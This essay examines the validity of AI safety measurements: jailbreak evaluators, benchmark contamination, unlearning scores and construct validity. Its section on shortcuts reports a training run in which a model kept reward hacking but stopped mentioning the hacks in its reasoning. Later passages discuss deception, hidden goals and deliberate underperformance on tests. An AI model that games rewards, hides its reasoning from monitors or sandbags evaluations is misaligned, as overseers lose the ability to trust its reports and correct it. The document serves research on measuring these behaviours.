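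Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because a judge would struggle to distinguish an attempt to recite a book from a new text inspired by it. The method suits literal copying, but it doesn't count an attack as successful if the model retells the plot in new words or tries to recite the book and fails. For the other text requests, a language model acts as judge and counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the malware it produces doesn't run. The researchers attribute the lower success rates for copyright to the stricter standard for copying, so the difference isn't evidence that models guard against reciting books more carefully than against writing malware.

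The copyright score also depends on both whether a model complies with a request and whether it has memorized the text. The largest models had higher success rates on these requests, perhaps because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text. A model that complies with every request but has memorized nothing would look as safe as one that always refuses.

Later in 2024, COPYBENCH added counts of copied events and characters, which cover some of what HarmBench's overlap score misses. Other researchers have paid more attention to the judge that HarmBench uses for the remaining requests. This judge agreed with human labels 93.2 percent of the time in the original study and has since done well in two comparisons on other data.

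### Refusals and harmful answers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Early studies often measured success with a keyword search, counting any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) doubted these results in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce an earlier paper's 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the model's full answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

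They collected 1,361 responses to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 jailbreaks and four models. One of the models had no safety training, which ensured that some of the answers were harmful. Five people rated the responses, and the researchers took the median rating on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is:

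score = 0 for a refusal, and otherwise (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

| Evaluator | Average bias | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| *Always answer "harmless"* | −0.18 to −0.24 | 0.18 to 0.24 | – |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The range in the second row follows from the paper's published figures, though the paper does not report it. People gave about three-quarters of the responses the lowest rating, so a program that rated every response harmless would have had less than half the average error of the keyword search. Four of the seven other evaluators in the study also did worse than that program would have.

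The last column compares rankings of the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The negative correlation means that jailbreaks with better keyword scores tended to be less effective according to people. Souly and colleagues found a likely reason when they tried the jailbreaks on the model without safety training. Those that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A researcher who kept choosing the jailbreak with the fewest refusals could therefore end up with one that produces useless answers.

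*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer evaluators. One of its two test sets has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini. None is an explicit refusal, but people labeled 73 as successful attacks. An evaluator that detected refusals perfectly and counted every other response as a successful attack would report a success rate of 100 percent, while the human labels give 22 percent.

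JailbreakBench's judge is 85.5 percent accurate on this set, but a program that always answered "failed" would be right 78 percent of the time. The judge's precision and F1 imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. These errors partly cancel out, so its estimate of the success rate, 26 percent, is close to the human figure. The judge might be good enough for estimating a rough average, but not for deciding which answers are dangerous.

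JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the best evaluator on both test sets. It was 95.2 percent accurate on the 330 responses. This result is more convincing than its result on the other set, which the JADES team built.

### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score is supposed to measure how well a model handles new questions. If the questions were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the score may be too high. Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words from the test.

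*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily rewording defeats such a search. In one problem from a math benchmark, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." Training Llama 2 13B on rephrased questions raised its score from 28.7 to 95.3 on that benchmark and from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

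The researchers then tested detection methods on MMLU questions from three subjects, using 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs. A search for shared 10-grams had an F1 of 0 on the rephrased questions in every subject. A method that used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Flagging every pair would score 0.67. The zero was almost guaranteed, because the rephrasing procedure checked each new version for overlap and rewrote any that had it. The result shows that someone can evade the search, but it doesn't measure how much the search misses in ordinary data.

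In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1 percent sample of its earlier training data for duplicates that nobody had planted. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. No standard method removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates they found. They found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming tests.

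Many of these examples may not come from the benchmarks. One MBPP problem is to write code that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write for themselves. Independent creation would be a defense to a copyright claim, but it matters less here because the model has trained on the task either way.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they examined only the closest matches and their judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also marked up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates in a hand-labeled sample as duplicates. If its errors were independent, checking 100 unrelated examples at that rate would produce at least one false duplicate 99.7 percent of the time. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, but even if it removed nine-tenths of the mistakes, the chance of at least one false duplicate would still be about 42 percent. The reported share of problems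 with a duplicate could therefore be too high.

They also found that adding synthetic duplicates at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training examples raised scores by 10 to 11 points on unseen questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so this result doesn't show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated. In the same search, they did find at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, another reasoning test, word for word in one of the training sets. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

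Developers still differ in how they search training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, looked for shared 8-grams and warns that this won't find paraphrased or translated questions. It found matches in at most 0.026 percent of the documents in any part of the data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) added a language-model judge to catch rewording. About 0.09 percent of the post-training samples were removed, but they matched 6.0 percent of the questions in the benchmarks checked. Developers should report both shares, because a tiny share of the training data can affect a much larger share of a test.

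A high score alone can't show that training data was contaminated. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding three copies of six benchmarks to a small training set gave an average score of 53.3, compared with 42.5 for a clean set of similar size. But training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average, 61.2.

### Forgetting the words and keeping the knowledge

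Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private details. Researchers often measure it with shared wording. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) explains the scores in MUSE, a common benchmark. One compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original. Another asks questions about the material and compares the answers with reference answers. Both use ROUGE. *GONE* (2026) defines success for a set of questions as:

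unlearning efficacy = 1 − average ROUGE-L recall

Suppose the reference answer is "the author was born in Lisbon in 1970." A model that answers "the author was born in Madrid in 1980" matches six of the eight words, so its efficacy is 0.25. A model that answers "Lisbon, 1970" matches two words and gets 0.75, the better score, even though it still gives the correct answer.

Real tests have produced similar mistakes. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) found high ROUGE-L scores for wrong answers in familiar wording and lower scores for correct answers in new wording. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 even though the rephrased answer still revealed private information. The same paper found that incomprehensible answers could score close to zero, which would count as almost perfect forgetting.

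A judge that understood the answers would catch these errors, but it would still assess only the model's outputs for one set of prompts. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning," reviews ways of recovering supposedly forgotten material, including rewording the question, asking it in another language, training the model a little more, and quantizing the model, which stores its weights with less precision. The material a tester recovers is therefore a lower bound on what the model retains, as in an extraction test.

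Whether the remaining knowledge is a problem depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A model that stops reciting a history book but still knows the facts in it may satisfy copyright law, but unlearning meant to protect privacy has failed if the model still gives out a home address from the document it no longer recites.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. One such sign is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through an unintended shortcut. A safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes what happened when a penalty for shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

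| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

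The 61 percent figure measures how often certain words appeared, so it doesn't show that the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by 61 percent. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, or 10 percent, while the number of unmentioned hacks would rise from 11 to 46.

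This is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than the keyword search for refusals, which was a poor measure to begin with. At the start, the reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten of the hacks that Google identified, but it became less informative under training pressure. Google's count of silent hacks depends on recognizable signs in the solutions, so it could miss a new kind of shortcut that leaves none. The result also comes from one small run, and the figures might be quite different for a larger model.

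### How often researchers check their measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in alignment benchmarks, which measure properties such as "harmlessness."

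These figures describe what papers reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. Only 8.1 percent of the benchmarks were about alignment, and the percentages could differ for those alone. The reviewers' judgments were only moderately consistent, with an average kappa of 0.524 on 46 papers that two people reviewed.

### Checks for a safety measurement

The failures in these four kinds of measurement suggest five checks:

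1. State the property precisely. "Gives specific, usable help with the request" is a better target for a jailbreak test than "does not refuse." An unlearning study should say whether the aim is to stop recitation or to remove knowledge.
2. Compare the scores with labels from people who don't know which model or method produced each output. Raters who know that an answer came from a newly safety-trained model might judge it more kindly. Report how well they agree with one another, too.
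3. Report trivial baselines, such as a program that calls every answer harmless. Easy tests help as well. Mazeika and colleagues gave jailbreak evaluators random harmless paragraphs, and one earlier method classified only 28.2 percent of them correctly.
4. Measure the error rates again after anyone has optimized against the score, using the new outputs. In Google's run, this would have meant looking for shortcuts in the solutions after the penalty had changed the reasoning.
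5. Say whether the result is a lower bound. A search for matching phrases can show that at least some test questions were in the training data, but finding none doesn't show that the data is clean. Some results, such as the count of duplicates in Olmo 3's data, could be wrong in either direction.

A second automated judge may not be enough for the fourth check. Mazeika and colleagues forbid researchers from optimizing attacks against HarmBench's main judge and supply a second judge for that purpose. On the same labeled examples, the main judge made 41 errors and the second made 51, and 26 of the errors were on the same examples. If the errors were independent, the judges would have shared only about four. An attack that exploits one judge's mistakes would therefore often work on the other, so people should label some of the optimized outputs as well.

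### Properties with no reference work

These checks are easiest to apply when evaluators have something to compare an output with. They can use the reference work in a copying dispute, the test question in contamination research, and the material the model is supposed to forget in unlearning research. Even for jailbreaks, Souly and colleagues chose requests whose answers people could verify online.

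There may be nothing comparable for deception, because a lie and an honest mistake can use exactly the same words, just as two poets can independently write the same poem. Telling them apart requires knowing how the output was produced, so raters who see only the output would have to guess. A hidden goal can be even harder to detect, because a model might behave normally until it has a chance to act on that goal.

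Disputes about copying can also go to court. Judges may disagree, as they did about the Miles Davis tattoo, but a ruling eventually binds the parties. If a developer and an outside evaluator disagree about whether a model deceived someone, they may have no accepted definition to apply and no body with the authority to decide.

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with traits that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues note that formal tests of construct validity began with such traits. Researchers check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same trait, whether it is measuring something else, and whether it predicts later behavior. A deception test could go through the same checks. For example, its scores should not simply follow a model's general ability, and they should help predict what the model does in real use. But several tests could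 agree because they all miss the same thing.

Researchers can also create a reference by training a model to have a known hidden goal, then check whether an evaluation finds it. The Nemotron developers did something similar when they tested their contamination search on planted examples. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged on its own, so a high detection rate would be weaker evidence about ordinary models.

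A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas a novel stays the same however often someone compares it with an output. The model could hide the behavior that evaluators are looking for, and if it did so consistently, repeating the same evaluation would produce the same reassuring result each time. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.
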